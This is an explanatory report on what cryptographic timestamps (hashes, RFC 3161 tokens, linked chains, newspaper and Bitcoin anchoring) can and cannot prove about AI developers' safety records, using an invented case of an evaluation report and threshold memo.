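# What a trusted timestamp on an AI safety record does and does not prove

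## Safety records and the tools used to date them

A trusted timestamp is evidence that a particular digital file existed by a particular time, and people who distrust the file's owner can check it themselves. Paper ages and shows erasures, but Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) pointed out in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that tampering with a digital file may leave no sign, so any dating method has to work on the data and not on the disk that holds it.

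An AI developer's safety records are the files that document its safety work, such as evaluation reports, risk thresholds, release decisions and incident reports. Some are required by law. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework that covers how they define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new model, and report critical incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovery. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for a similar framework with tiers of risk. Developers that sign the code confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, and normally give regulators a report on the model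 by the day it goes on the market.

Developers hold much more information than these rules make public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers could share with governments, outside experts and one another, including near misses, evidence that a model can deceive people or help build weapons, and cases where internal review procedures failed. Much of this is too sensitive to publish, so a useful dating method must work without showing the file to anyone.

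A record here means one exact file, down to the last character. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, is dated 7 April 2026, but its changelog lists edits from 10 April. Most of them clarify wording, and one adds page numbers. The tools described below treat the two versions of the report as unrelated files, so a timestamp on the 7 April version does not cover the later one. Redaction also produces a separate file. California lets developers black out trade secrets in what they publish, provided they keep the unredacted information for five years, but a timestamp on the public version does not date the full one.

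Three claims about safety records turn on a date:

- The developer finished the evaluation before it released the model.
- It fixed the threshold before anyone knew the result.
- It reported the incident promptly.

Claims that an evaluation was finished before release, that a threshold was set before staff saw the result, and that an incident was reported promptly need different evidence. The release date is usually public, so for the evaluation it is enough to show that the finished report existed by then. The threshold is harder to verify because someone must also show that the result came later. A memo that provably existed on 1 March is weak evidence if staff had already seen the score in February. Promptness depends on when the developer learned of the incident, and a developer that reported late has an incentive to give a later date.

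Bayer and colleagues stated the general rule that, to show a document existed before some moment, its owner must use it to cause an event that other people can observe. A timestamp is one such event. They added that the owner can show the document was created after some moment only if it contains information that nobody could have predicted before then.

### Hashes

Timestamping a record usually starts with a hash, a short fixed-length value computed from a file. With the 224-bit version of SHA-3, a standard hash function, the output is always 56 letters and digits, whether the file is a one-line memo or a thousand pages. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different output. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than possible hashes, but nobody can feasibly find such a pair (a "collision"). For a sound 224-bit hash, finding one by brute force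 takes around 2^112 attempts.

AI developers already use hashes to commit to documents they are not ready to show. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described software flaws that Anthropic's model had found, most of which vendors had not yet patched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so they published the SHA-3 hashes of 15 documents instead. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Anyone can then hash the released document and compare the result with the hash published in April.

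The scheme relies on two properties of the hash function. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the document, so the contents stay secret, and Anthropic cannot publish a hash now and later produce a different document that matches it. Carlini and colleagues base the scheme on the first property, known as pre-image resistance, and say the second holds for similar reasons. Strictly, the second property is collision resistance, because the publisher chooses both documents. Carlini and colleagues also state plainly that a hash proves nothing about what is in the files, which could be empty.

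### Guessable records and salts

A hash doesn't keep a file secret if an outsider can guess the file's contents. If a developer hashes a one-line record that gives a test score as a whole percentage, there are only 101 possible lines, and anyone who knows the wording can hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* describes the same attack on a person's age, with 83 values to try between 18 and 100. A forty-page report is as easy to guess as the single line if it follows a public template and contains only one unknown number.

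The developer can remedy this by adding a random value, called a salt, to the record before hashing the two together. Salting is established practice. The IETF's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, an internet standard for digital credentials that let holders reveal some details and hide others, puts a salt beside each hidden value. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so an attacker who could previously try 101 lines now has to try each one with every possible salt.

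The developer keeps the salt secret until it discloses the record, then hands over both. If it loses the salt, it can no longer show that the record matches the hash. The salt doesn't let the developer substitute a different score later, because that would require a collision, in which a different score and salt produce the same hash.

A salt does not hide how many records there are. If a developer publishes one hash per incident report, anyone can count the incidents. The IETF standard recommends adding decoy hashes where the count would reveal sensitive information. But outsiders cannot tell decoys from real entries, so they can no longer count the real safety records.

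### Signatures

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of security flaws, with a hash and a "date committed" for each finding. A hash doesn't show when it was computed. According to the ledger's note, the date comes from the company's records and can be earlier than the day on which anyone computed or listed the hash. Outsiders therefore have to take the company's word for the date, and can confirm only the day on which the hash became visible.

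A date that does not depend on the developer has to come from someone else, and readers have to be able to check that it did. Digital signatures make that check possible. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone can then check the signature against the message and the public key. The check passes only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* gives the everyday example of a web browser that uses a signature scheme to make sure it has reached the authentic website.

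A signature shows who signed a report but not when, because a developer can put any date on its own report and the signature will still verify. The developer can get better evidence of the date by having an outside service, called a time-stamping authority (TSA), sign the report's hash together with the current time. RFC 3161, an internet specification, sets out how a TSA works. The TSA receives only the hash, so the report stays private.

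The tools used to date safety records depend on cryptography that can be broken. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so readers cannot tell from the statement whether a particular signature scheme is affected. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

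A signature can remain useful after its signature scheme is broken. Bayer and colleagues showed in 1992 that the owner can timestamp the file and its signature together while the scheme is still secure. The timestamp then proves that the signature dates from a time when only the holder of the key could have made it. They extended the method to timestamps themselves, correcting an earlier mistake by Haber and Stornetta. The owner has to re-stamp the file along with the old certificate, because re-stamping the certificate alone doesn't help once someone can find collisions in the old hash function.

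### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A service that stamps thousands of files a day can use a Merkle tree to publish one hash instead of thousands. This is a tree of hashes whose top value, the root, commits to every file beneath it.

Four files, F1 to F4, can be represented by a single hash. Hashing each file gives four values, a, b, c and d, called the leaves. Hashing a and b together gives g, and hashing c and d together gives h. Hashing g and h together gives k, the root. If someone alters a word in F3, c changes, which changes h and therefore k. The letters follow Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves.

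Now suppose the service has published k, and the owner of F3 wants to show that F3 was among the four files. The owner hands over F3 and two hashes, d and g. That short list is an inclusion proof, and checking it takes four steps:

1. Hash F3 to get c.
2. Join c and d, in that order, and hash them to get h.
3. Join g and h and hash them to get a root.
4. Compare that root with the published k.

If the two match, F3 was in the tree. The order within each pair matters, so the proof must also show which side each hash goes on. Proofs stay short even for large numbers of files, since a balanced tree of N files needs about log2(N) hashes per proof, which is two for four files and 20 for a million.

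Laurie and colleagues add a safeguard by putting one byte in front of the data when hashing a file and a different byte when hashing a pair. Without it, someone could present the joined values a and b as a file, and that file's hash would be g.

An inclusion proof reveals little about the other files in the tree. Someone who checks F3 sees d but not F4, and g but neither F1 nor F2. This protects confidential records as long as they are hard to guess. The proof for F3 does disclose the hash of F4 to whoever checks it, so salting a short record is even more important in a shared tree. A person who checks F3 also learns nothing about the contents of the other three files.

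A log uses the same structure for a list that keeps growing. The operator adds entries at the end, recomputes the root, and from time to time signs a checkpoint, which states the number of entries in the log and the current root.

### A threshold memo and a test report

From here on, this report uses an invented case. A developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 20% on a test of hazardous biology. A memo, T, states this threshold and has a timestamp of 1 March. An evaluation report, R, gives the new model's score as 14%. R has a timestamp of 3 March, 10:00:00 UTC, and its hash is also recorded in a log. Because 14% is below the threshold, the framework requires no extra safeguards, and the developer releases the model on 10 March.

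On its face the sequence is what an outsider would hope for, with the threshold in place before the report and the report in place a week before the release. How much of that impression the evidence supports depends on what the stamp on R can establish. A reader might want it to answer five questions:

1. Did R exist by 10:00:00 UTC on 3 March?
2. Did the developer make R no earlier than that, or had the report been lying in a drawer since February?
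3. Is R the only version, or does a second stamped report give a different score?
4. Is the log that holds R the only log, or does its operator show other people another history?
5. Is anything missing, such as a test run that the developer never entered?

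## What an RFC 3161 timestamp establishes

The stamp on report R can show that R existed by about 10:00 UTC on 3 March. The developer gets the stamp in a short exchange of messages with a time-stamping authority. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) specified this exchange in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, better known as RFC 3161, and time-stamping services still commonly use the protocol.

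### The request and the token

The developer first hashes R. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte value. The developer then sends the TSA a request containing this value, the name of the hash function and a nonce, a large random number that the developer's software picks anew for each request.

The TSA checks that it recognises the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It then reads its clock and signs the time and hash together to produce the token. If it can't issue a token, for instance because its time source is unavailable or it considers the hash function too weak, it returns an error code.

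The main fields of R's token might look like this:

| Field | Value for R | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| messageImprint | SHA-256 and R's 32-byte hash | Which file the token covers |
| genTime | 3 March, 10:00:00 UTC | When the TSA created the token |
| accuracy | 1 second | How far genTime may be from the true time |
| serialNumber | 48213 | A number that no other token from this TSA has |
| ordering | false | Whether genTime alone is enough to put this TSA's tokens in order |
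| nonce | The developer's random number | Which request the token answers |
| policy | An identifier | The rules under which the TSA issued the token |

The accuracy field is optional in RFC 3161. If it is missing, the reader may have to look up the accuracy in the TSA's policy. ETSI's *Time-stamping protocol and time-stamp token profiles* (2016), a European standard that narrows the options in RFC 3161, makes the field compulsory and requires TSAs to support an accuracy of one second.

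The developer can also ask the TSA to include its certificate, a file in which another organisation confirms that a particular public key belongs to the TSA. This is worth doing because the TSA otherwise leaves the certificate out, and someone who checks R years later will need it and may have trouble finding it.

### Checking the token

The developer should check the token as soon as it arrives, to confirm that the signature is valid and that the token contains the hash and nonce the developer sent. Without a nonce, someone between the developer and the TSA could send back an old token for the same hash, and a developer with no reliable clock of its own would not notice.

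*Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003), which sets out rules for running a TSA, adds that the requester should make sure the hash in the token matches the file. If the developer's software hashed the wrong draft, the TSA could not tell. The error might go unnoticed until somebody disputes the date, when it would be too late to get a stamp for 3 March.

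An outsider who later receives R and its token can check them as follows:

1. Hash R with the function that the token names, and compare the result with messageImprint.
2. Check the signature on the token against the public key in the TSA's certificate.
3. Check that the certificate is meant for time-stamping, that it comes from an issuer the outsider trusts, and that the issuer has not revoked it.
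4. Look up the policy and decide whether its rules are strict enough.
5. Read genTime and accuracy.

The outsider doesn't need the nonce, because an old token for R's hash would still be good evidence. It would show that R existed even earlier.

The third check requires the outsider to trust another organisation, the certificate's issuer. If the issuer confirmed the wrong public key, an impostor could sign tokens in the TSA's name and they would pass. Issuers also revoke certificates, for example after someone steals a TSA's key. Pinkas and colleagues therefore warn that a token that passes today may fail later, and that readers have to check the certificate's status each time they rely on the token.

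### What a valid token proves

If every check passes, R's exact bytes existed no later than genTime plus accuracy. For this token, that is 10:00:01 UTC on 3 March, one second after genTime.

The TSA must have received R's hash before putting it in a token. Nobody can pick a hash and then write a report to fit it, so somebody must already have had R when the TSA created the token. The TSA's clock may be off by up to a second, so the TSA created the token no later than 10:00:01.

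Subtracting the accuracy from genTime gives 09:59:59, the earliest time the TSA could have created the token. This lower limit applies only to the token, not to R, which may have been weeks old by then.

All of this assumes that the TSA's clock was right to within the stated accuracy. A fast clock does no harm, because R still existed by the later time it gives. But a slow clock can produce a token dated before R existed. If the clock were an hour behind, the developer could finish R at 10:50, request a stamp at 11:00 and receive a token for 10:00. In the invented case, the developer released the model a week after the stamp, so the stamp would falsely suggest that the report came first only if the clock were at least a week slow.

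The conclusion also assumes that only the TSA could use its private key. Anyone else who had the key could sign a token with whatever time they liked.

The hash function also has to be sound. When Adams and colleagues wrote the specification in 2001, they used MD5 and SHA-1 as examples, and researchers have since found collisions in both. With a broken function, a developer could prepare two reports that give different scores but have the same hash, get one token, and decide later which report to show. A TSA should refuse hash functions it knows to be weak, but the specification leaves each TSA to decide which those are. The outsider should therefore check the hash function listed in the token, as well as whether the hashes match.

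### Putting two tokens in order

One second hardly matters when the model's release is a week away, but it can matter when a developer's software stamps records automatically, for instance when it stamps a pass mark just before a short test and the score just after it.

Suppose the token for the pass mark has a genTime of 10:00:00.0 and the token for the score has a genTime of 10:00:01.5. Both have an accuracy of one second. The TSA created the pass mark's token between 09:59:59.0 and 10:00:01.0, and the score's token between 10:00:00.5 and 10:00:02.5. The two ranges overlap for half a second, so the TSA may have stamped the score first.

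The rule that Adams and colleagues give is that two tokens have a definite order only if their genTimes differ by more than the sum of their accuracies:

|genTime₂ − genTime₁| > accuracy₁ + accuracy₂

Here the right-hand side is 2 seconds, and a gap of 1.5 seconds is too small. A gap of 2.1 seconds would be enough.

But if a TSA sets the ordering field to true, the outsider can order that TSA's tokens by genTime alone, no matter how close together they are. To order tokens from two different TSAs, the outsider still has to add up the accuracies.

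Developers who use European TSAs should not rely on the exception. ETSI's standard requires TSAs to leave the ordering field out or set it to false, and advises clients not to rely on the order of timestamps. Pinkas and colleagues also do not require a TSA to keep requests in order when they arrive at about the same time. A developer that needs to show the order can wait a few seconds after stamping the pass mark before starting the test.

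The tokens for threshold memo T and report R are two days apart, so the TSA certainly stamped T first, but the developer may still have written R first.

### What the TSA does not find out

RFC 3161 requires a time-stamping authority (TSA) to stamp only a hash of the file. The TSA must not examine the hash except to check its length. It also must not identify the requester in the token, though it may verify who its customers are separately, for example by having them log in.

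These rules keep a report confidential, but they also mean that the TSA vouches for nothing in it. R gives a score of 14%, and the TSA would also have signed if the score had been 41%, or if it had been sent 32 random bytes that were not the hash of any file. A developer that describes its results as "independently timestamped" gives readers no extra reason to believe them.

Some services do take the whole file, which they stamp and archive before sending an acknowledgement of receipt, according to *Security guidelines on the appropriate use of qualified electronic time stamps* (2016) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The service then holds a copy, but the developer has to trust it with the contents. Archiving a report doesn't involve checking whether its score is right.

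The token for R does not show that the developer wrote R, either. If a journalist with a leaked copy had requested the timestamp, the token would have looked the same. ENISA points out that a timestamp is not a signature and does not commit anyone to what a document contains. If a developer later disowned an embarrassing report, the timestamp alone would not prove that the report came from the developer.

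The developer can fix this by signing R and then timestamping the signature. An appendix to RFC 3161 describes the procedure. The signer sends the TSA a hash of the signature soon after making it, ideally within minutes or hours. An outsider then makes the usual checks on the token and two more on the developer's certificate. The time in the token must fall within the certificate's validity period, and any revocation must have come after that time. If all the checks pass, the outsider knows that the developer had signed R by 10:00:01 on 3 March.

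Signing does not reveal how many reports the developer had stamped. If it sent the TSA two versions of R, it would receive two tokens with unrelated hashes, and nothing in either token would connect them. Serial numbers wouldn't link them either, because they must be unique but need not be consecutive, and the TSA issues them to all its customers. The TSA's own records might show that both requests came from one account. But Pinkas and colleagues require the TSA to keep customer information confidential unless the customer agrees to disclosure or a court or other legal requirement compels it, so an outsider can't just ask how many reports the developer stamped in early March.

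### Rules for running a TSA

RFC 3161 requires a TSA to have "a trustworthy source of time", but it does not set overall security standards for TSAs. Adams and colleagues expected each TSA to publish its own policy so that customers could decide whether it was good enough. The policy field in the token points to that policy.

Pinkas and colleagues wrote a baseline policy that fills in much of what RFC 3161 leaves open. The TSA's clock must stay within one second of UTC, and its time must be traceable to one of the laboratories that maintain official versions of UTC. If the TSA detects that its clock has drifted beyond the stated accuracy, it must stop issuing tokens. At least two people must take part in generating its signing keys, and the keys must stay inside certified hardware. Staff in trusted roles must be free from conflicts of interest.

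A policy identifier in a token does not prove that the TSA follows the policy. Under the baseline, a TSA can either have an independent body assess it or claim to conform and provide evidence on request. An outsider relying on the date should find out which the TSA has done. The requirements are still in use in updated form: ETSI's *Policy and Security Requirements for Trust Service Providers issuing Time-Stamps* (draft, January 2025) derives from the same ETSI specification that Pinkas and colleagues reproduced.

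### When the developer runs its own TSA

An organisation can run its own TSA. Adams and colleagues note that it might want one for internal use, and the baseline policy also covers services for a closed group of users.

Suppose the developer had stamped R with its own TSA. The developer would then control both the clock and the private key. It could finish R on 9 March, the day before the release, set the clock back to 3 March and issue a token that passes the checks on the hash, signature and certificate. For an outsider, that token would be no better evidence of when R existed than a date the developer typed on the report and signed.

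An internal TSA can still help inside the company. If a separate department runs it, the evaluation team can't backdate a report on its own, and the company's auditors can use the tokens to reconstruct who had finished what by when. Outsiders get some of this benefit if they have good reason to believe the two departments are really separate. Their separation is hard to establish when whether the company broke its own safety rules depends on the date, because everyone involved works for the company.

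A timestamp's independence depends on who controls the equipment, not on who owns the building that houses it. Pinkas and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an outside TSA installs a time-stamping unit on a customer's premises, manages it remotely and takes responsibility for the service. A token from a unit in the developer's data centre could therefore be independent, provided the developer can't tamper with the clock or extract the key.

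The outsider can find out who runs a TSA from its certificate. If the TSA is a company or other legal entity, ETSI's standard requires the certificate to include its full registered name and country. A subsidiary may have a different name from its parent company, so the outsider may also need to look up who owns the TSA.

### What EU law adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, gives special weight in court to qualified electronic time stamps, which only officially approved providers can issue. A qualified stamp must use an accurate time source linked to UTC and bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes to the data. The provider must sign or seal the stamp, or use an equivalent method.

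A qualified stamp carries a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data is intact. If someone disputes R's date in an EU court and R has a qualified stamp, the challenger has to show that the date is wrong. If R has an ordinary stamp, the developer may have to show that the TSA's clock and key were sound. The EU amended the regulation in 2024 but left the wording of this presumption unchanged. The UK has the same presumption in its own version of the article, *Legal effect of electronic time stamps*.

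European Union rules forbid courts to reject a timestamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or not qualified, but the presumption covers only qualified stamps. The regulation does not apply to services used exclusively within closed systems, which limits what a developer could gain from a purely internal TSA. Providers outside the EU can issue stamps equivalent to qualified ones only if the EU has recognised their country's services.

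"Intact" means that the R in court is the same file that the provider stamped. The presumption does not cover whether the 14% score is correct, who wrote R, when they wrote it, or whether the developer had another version stamped.

Other parts of the same regulation cover some of these points, which makes it harder to argue that the article on timestamps covers them too. If a company puts a qualified electronic seal on a document, a court will presume that the document's stated origin is correct. A court will also presume that records in a qualified electronic ledger are in the correct chronological order. That would help a developer whose records are less than two seconds apart, but it does not cover records the developer never entered.

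Incident reports need yet another service, one that records delivery. Under California's 15-day deadline, a timestamp from day 10 shows that the report existed by then, but not that the developer submitted it on time. ENISA notes that a timestamp does not prove that anyone sent or received a document, and recommends a qualified electronic delivery service for proving either. In the EU, such a service carries a legal presumption that the identified sender sent the data, that the identified recipient received it, and that the recorded dates of sending and receipt are accurate.

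Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025), a token that its TSA declares to be qualified should contain a standard statement saying so. Because the TSA writes that statement itself, an outsider should also look for the provider in the official lists that member states publish. Approved providers must pay for an independent audit at least every two years. If an approved provider breaks the rules and causes someone a loss, EU law presumes that it acted negligently or intentionally unless it proves otherwise. With an ordinary provider, the person who suffered the loss must prove negligence or intent.

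The European Commission's rules took effect in October 2025 and made ETSI's two time-stamping standards, with some changes, the reference for qualified stamps. The changes include a quarterly vulnerability scan, a yearly penetration test and a requirement to use hash functions from an EU-approved list. Providers may show in other ways that they comply with the regulation. Those that follow the standards can't use the ordering field, so even qualified stamps from the same provider may have no definite order if they are less than two seconds apart.

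## Linked and anchored timestamps, and how a stamp can be false

An RFC 3161 token is only as trustworthy as the TSA that signs it. If the TSA's staff agreed to help the developer, they could sign R's hash on 9 March and enter 3 March as the time, and the token would pass every check in the previous section. Audits and legal liability make this less likely, but nothing in the token rules it out.

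Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, set out to design a service that could not issue a false stamp, even deliberately. If a program needs only a file and a time to produce a valid stamp, someone can run it next week and enter today's time. To prevent this, they made each stamp depend on other people, whom the forger does not control.

### Linking each stamp to the one before

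In their linking scheme, the service numbers its certificates and copies data from each one into the next. The nth customer sends a file's hash, yₙ, and a customer number, IDₙ. The service signs this certificate and sends it back:

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

Here tₙ is the time and Lₙ is the link to the previous certificate:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

The link contains the previous customer's time, number and file hash. It also contains a hash of the previous link, computed with the function H. That link contains a hash of the one before it, and so on back to the start. Once the next request arrives, the service tells customer n who sent it.

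Someone who doubts R's certificate first checks the signature, then asks the next customer for their certificate, whose link should contain R's hash. The doubter can continue through later customers, or work backwards through earlier ones, for as long as they like.

The chain is meant to stop the service from postdating or backdating a stamp. The service can't give a file a future date, because the certificate would have to contain the requests made just before that date, and nobody has made them yet. It can't backdate a file to last week either, because customers already hold the certificates that followed, and those don't contain the file's hash. These limits apply only to when the file was stamped, and it may have been written much earlier.

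The scheme only places R between two neighbouring requests, which is imprecise if the service has three customers a day. It also relies on customers keeping their certificates. A second version reduces this reliance by linking each certificate to the previous k, so a doubter has to find only one of the next k customers. Haber and Stornetta saw one remaining way to cheat, which was to fake a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious doubter.

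### Letting the hash choose the signers

Their other scheme needs no central service. The customer feeds the file's hash into a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The output determines which k people from a public directory will sign, and each of them signs the hash together with the time. The k signatures make up the stamp. Because the hash determines the signers, the customer can't choose friends.

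To cheat, the developer needs a version of its report whose hash picks k people who are all willing to lie. If a fraction ε of the directory is dishonest, finding such a version takes (1/ε)^k attempts on average. With half the directory dishonest and 80 signers, that is 2^80, or about 10^24 attempts. Even if 90% were dishonest, about 526 signers would give the same protection.

Haber and Stornetta note that a forger must also find a plausible document to go with a convenient hash. If the record is salted, the developer can get around this by changing the salt and trying again without touching the text. The number of signers therefore has to be large enough on its own to make forgery impractical. Someone also has to control who joins the directory, or the developer could fill it with invented people. The signers also have to answer requests promptly, which is hard to arrange with hundreds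 of strangers.

### Just's backdating attack

Mike Just showed in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* that the linking scheme, which looks more practical, doesn't work as described. One customer colluding with the service can backdate a file without a long fake chain or any other accomplices.

Suppose the developer finishes R on 9 March and wants a stamp from 3 March. It has prepared for this by regularly sending the service meaningless files to stamp. The attack then goes as follows:

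1. At 09:59 on 3 March, the service issues certificate 500 to a bank. At 10:00 it issues certificate 501 to the developer for a meaningless file, and tells the bank that the developer came next. Other customers follow, and by 9 March the chain has reached certificate 900.
2. On 9 March, the service issues a second certificate 501. This one contains R's hash, a time of 10:00 on 3 March, and a link to the bank's certificate.
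3. The next genuine request comes from a hospital. The service links the hospital's certificate to the new certificate 501 instead of to certificate 900.

A doubter who works backwards from R finds that its link matches the bank's certificate, and the bank truthfully confirms that the developer came next. A doubter who works forwards reaches the hospital, which knows nothing about the fraud and produces a certificate that contains R's hash. If a doubter follows the original chain to the developer, the developer shows the certificate for the meaningless file.

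The attackers never need a collision, so the attack works even if the hash function is sound. The hash in a certificate fixes what came before it but not what comes after it, so the service can attach two different certificates to the bank's. R sits on a separate branch that never rejoins the original chain. Inserting R into the original chain would take a collision, as Haber and Stornetta correctly argued, because certificate 502 and its successors would have to cover R.

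The fraud does leave traces. Two certificates are numbered 501, and the hospital's certificate is dated six days after its neighbour. Just considers limiting the gap between neighbours, but notes that nobody would have had a reason to set a limit before learning of the attack, and that it might still be hard to enforce. A doubter who looked for a path between R's certificate and the original certificate 502 would also find none, but the scheme doesn't call for that comparison because it checks one file at a time.

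Linking each certificate to the previous k doesn't help much, since the developer only has to stamp k meaningless files in a row. If someone discovers both branches, the service can claim that someone stole its key, and an arbitrator can't tell which branch is real.

### Printing the hash in a newspaper

The attack fails if the service regularly publishes its latest hash where everyone can see it. Bayer and colleagues had already suggested combining a day's hashes into a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would keep on microfilm. According to the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, a company called Surety put this into practice in 1995 by printing its hashes in the *New York Times*. In this design the service hashes each new root together with the previously published hash, so every printed value also covers all the earlier ones.

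Suppose the service in the example prints its latest hash in a newspaper every morning. The value printed on 4 March covers the bank's certificate, the meaningless file and everything else stamped on 3 March. To convince a reader that R was also stamped that day, the developer has to show a path of hashes from R to that value. But R's branch began on 9 March, so the first printed value that can cover it is from 10 March. The developer could connect R to the earlier value only by finding a collision. Collision resistance therefore protects the date once the path has to reach a fixed, published value.

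Just stresses that the linking scheme is insecure without publication. Publication also lets a reader check a stamp by following the path from the file to the newspaper, instead of contacting other customers. The service's clock matters much less too, because the newspaper supplies the date.

That date is only as precise as the publication schedule. In *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues point out that with a tree scheme, readers still have to trust the service about the order of files within a round. They prefer to link every file in sequence, with extra links that let a reader skip most of the chain, so the number of steps between two stamps grows with the logarithm of the number of stamps issued.

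Publication can also protect an honest service. If someone presents a stamp that the service denies issuing, the service can disclose every stamp from that round and show that they produce the printed hash without the disputed one. This works only if the service has kept its records.

Readers still have to trust the newspaper to print the same value in every copy, and they need some copies to survive. The service can also refuse to stamp a file, but the customer will notice immediately.

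### Anchoring in Bitcoin

The Bitcoin blockchain can take the newspaper's place. It is a public list of payments, with copies kept on computers around the world. Operators called miners add a batch of payments, known as a block, about every ten minutes. Each block starts with an 80-byte header that contains the time, the hash of the previous header and the root of a Merkle tree of the block's payments.

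To add a block, a miner must find a header whose hash falls below a set limit, which takes an enormous number of attempts. Anyone can attach a second block to an old one, just as the service attached a second certificate to the bank's. But the network follows the branch that took the most work, so a forger would have to redo the work for every block after the old one and overtake the other miners. Decentralized Thoughts describes Bitcoin as paying miners to do the jobs of both the time-stamping service and the newspaper.

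OpenTimestamps, a free system that went into public testing in 2016, uses Bitcoin to date files. For R, the process would go like this:

1. The developer's software hashes R, adds a random value and hashes the result. It sends only this second hash, so the servers never see R's own.
2. An aggregation server collects all the hashes that arrive within one second, builds a Merkle tree from them and sends the root to a calendar server.
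3. The calendar server stores the root and promises to get it into Bitcoin. The developer has this promise about a second after making the request.
4. The calendar server combines many such roots in another Merkle tree and puts the top hash in a single Bitcoin payment.
5. A few hours later, once a miner has included that payment in a block, the developer's software downloads the rest of the proof and saves it with R.

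One payment can cover any number of files, so the system can be free. The finished proof is a list of operations, each of which either hashes the current value or adds another value before or after it. A reader starts with R's hash, carries out the operations in order and should arrive at the Merkle root in a particular block header.

A calendar server can go offline or fail to deliver a promised proof, so the software sends each request to two servers by default. A server can't forge a date, because the reader checks the finished proof against Bitcoin. The reader should check it against their own copy of the block headers. Looking up the header on a website is easier but requires trusting the website.

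Bitcoin's clock is much less precise than a TSA's, because the miner who creates a block chooses the time in its header. The network requires that time to be later than the median time of the previous 11 blocks, and its computers reject a block dated more than two hours ahead of their own clocks. A late time does no harm, since R still existed by then. An early time could make R look older than it is, but the median is normally only about an hour in the past, and miners would have to control a large share of the blocks to keep it further behind.

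The developer of OpenTimestamps estimated in 2016 that a block's time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, even if a sizeable minority of miners are trying to falsify it, and almost certainly to within a day. If R's proof leads to a block timestamped 13:00 on 3 March, a cautious reader can conclude that R existed by 13:00 on 4 March, six days before the release. The proof is too imprecise to show that a pass mark came a few minutes before a score.

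A developer can get both kinds of stamp by requesting a token from a TSA at 10:00 and immediately anchoring R and the token together. If the anchor is from 13:00 that day, a dishonest TSA could have made R look at most about three hours older than it was, plus any error in the block's time.

### What the reader has to trust

| Stamp | Source of the date | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
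| RFC 3161 token | The TSA's clock, often to within a second | The TSA's honesty, its clock, the security of its key, and the issuer of its certificate |
| Linked certificate, nothing published | The service's clock, with neighbouring certificates as a rough check | The service not to collude with a customer, and other customers to keep their certificates |
| Hash printed in a newspaper | The date of the newspaper | The newspaper to print the same hash in every copy, and libraries to keep copies |
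| Hash anchored in Bitcoin | The block's time, to within a few hours | That no group controls enough mining to rewrite the chain, and that the reader has the real chain |

All four depend on a sound hash function. For an AI safety record, the main difference is that a developer might pressure or buy a TSA but would find it far harder to change last month's newspapers or Bitcoin blocks. Anchoring is therefore most useful when readers suspect that the developer and the TSA are too close. If readers already trust the TSA, an anchor adds little on the day of stamping, though it may matter years later.

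### Stolen keys

Someone who steals the TSA's key can sign stamps with any past date. Readers can't tell these forged stamps from genuine ones, so the genuine ones lose their value as evidence. Buldas and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of simple signed stamps.

RFC 3161 treats the theft of a TSA's key differently from an ordinary closure. If a TSA shuts down and its key hasn't been stolen, the certificate's issuer revokes the certificate and should record the reason. Tokens from before the revocation remain valid if the reason is recorded, but otherwise readers must treat all the TSA's tokens as invalid. After a theft, readers can't trust any token signed with the stolen key, even one from years before the theft.

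A timestamp protects a developer's signature if someone later steals the signing key, but if the TSA's own key is stolen, its token needs other evidence that it is genuine. RFC 3161 suggests using the TSA's log of the tokens it issued or a second token from a different TSA. With two tokens, a forger would need both TSAs' keys. An anchor can also show that a token is genuine, provided the developer anchored it before the theft.

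The time limits in a linked chain don't depend on signatures, so someone who steals the service's key can't change the path from a file to a newspaper that has already been published. Buldas and colleagues still have the service sign its stamps, so that a customer who checks a stamp right away and finds an error has evidence against the service. The signature stops being useful as evidence once the key is no longer trustworthy.

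### Broken hash functions and renewal

A broken hash function is worse, because it can undermine every kind of stamp. Haber and Stornetta write that completed bank transfers still stand if someone later breaks the function that protected them, whereas breaking a hash function used for timestamps casts doubt on every timestamp made with it.

The damage from a broken hash function depends on which attack the break allows. If a developer can find collisions, new stamps are unreliable, because one stamp can cover two different reports. A stamp that provably predates the break is still reliable, since the developer could not have prepared such a pair then. But if someone can construct a different file that matches the existing hash of R, even the oldest stamps are in doubt. It can also be hard to tell when a break happened, because the first person to find it may not disclose it.

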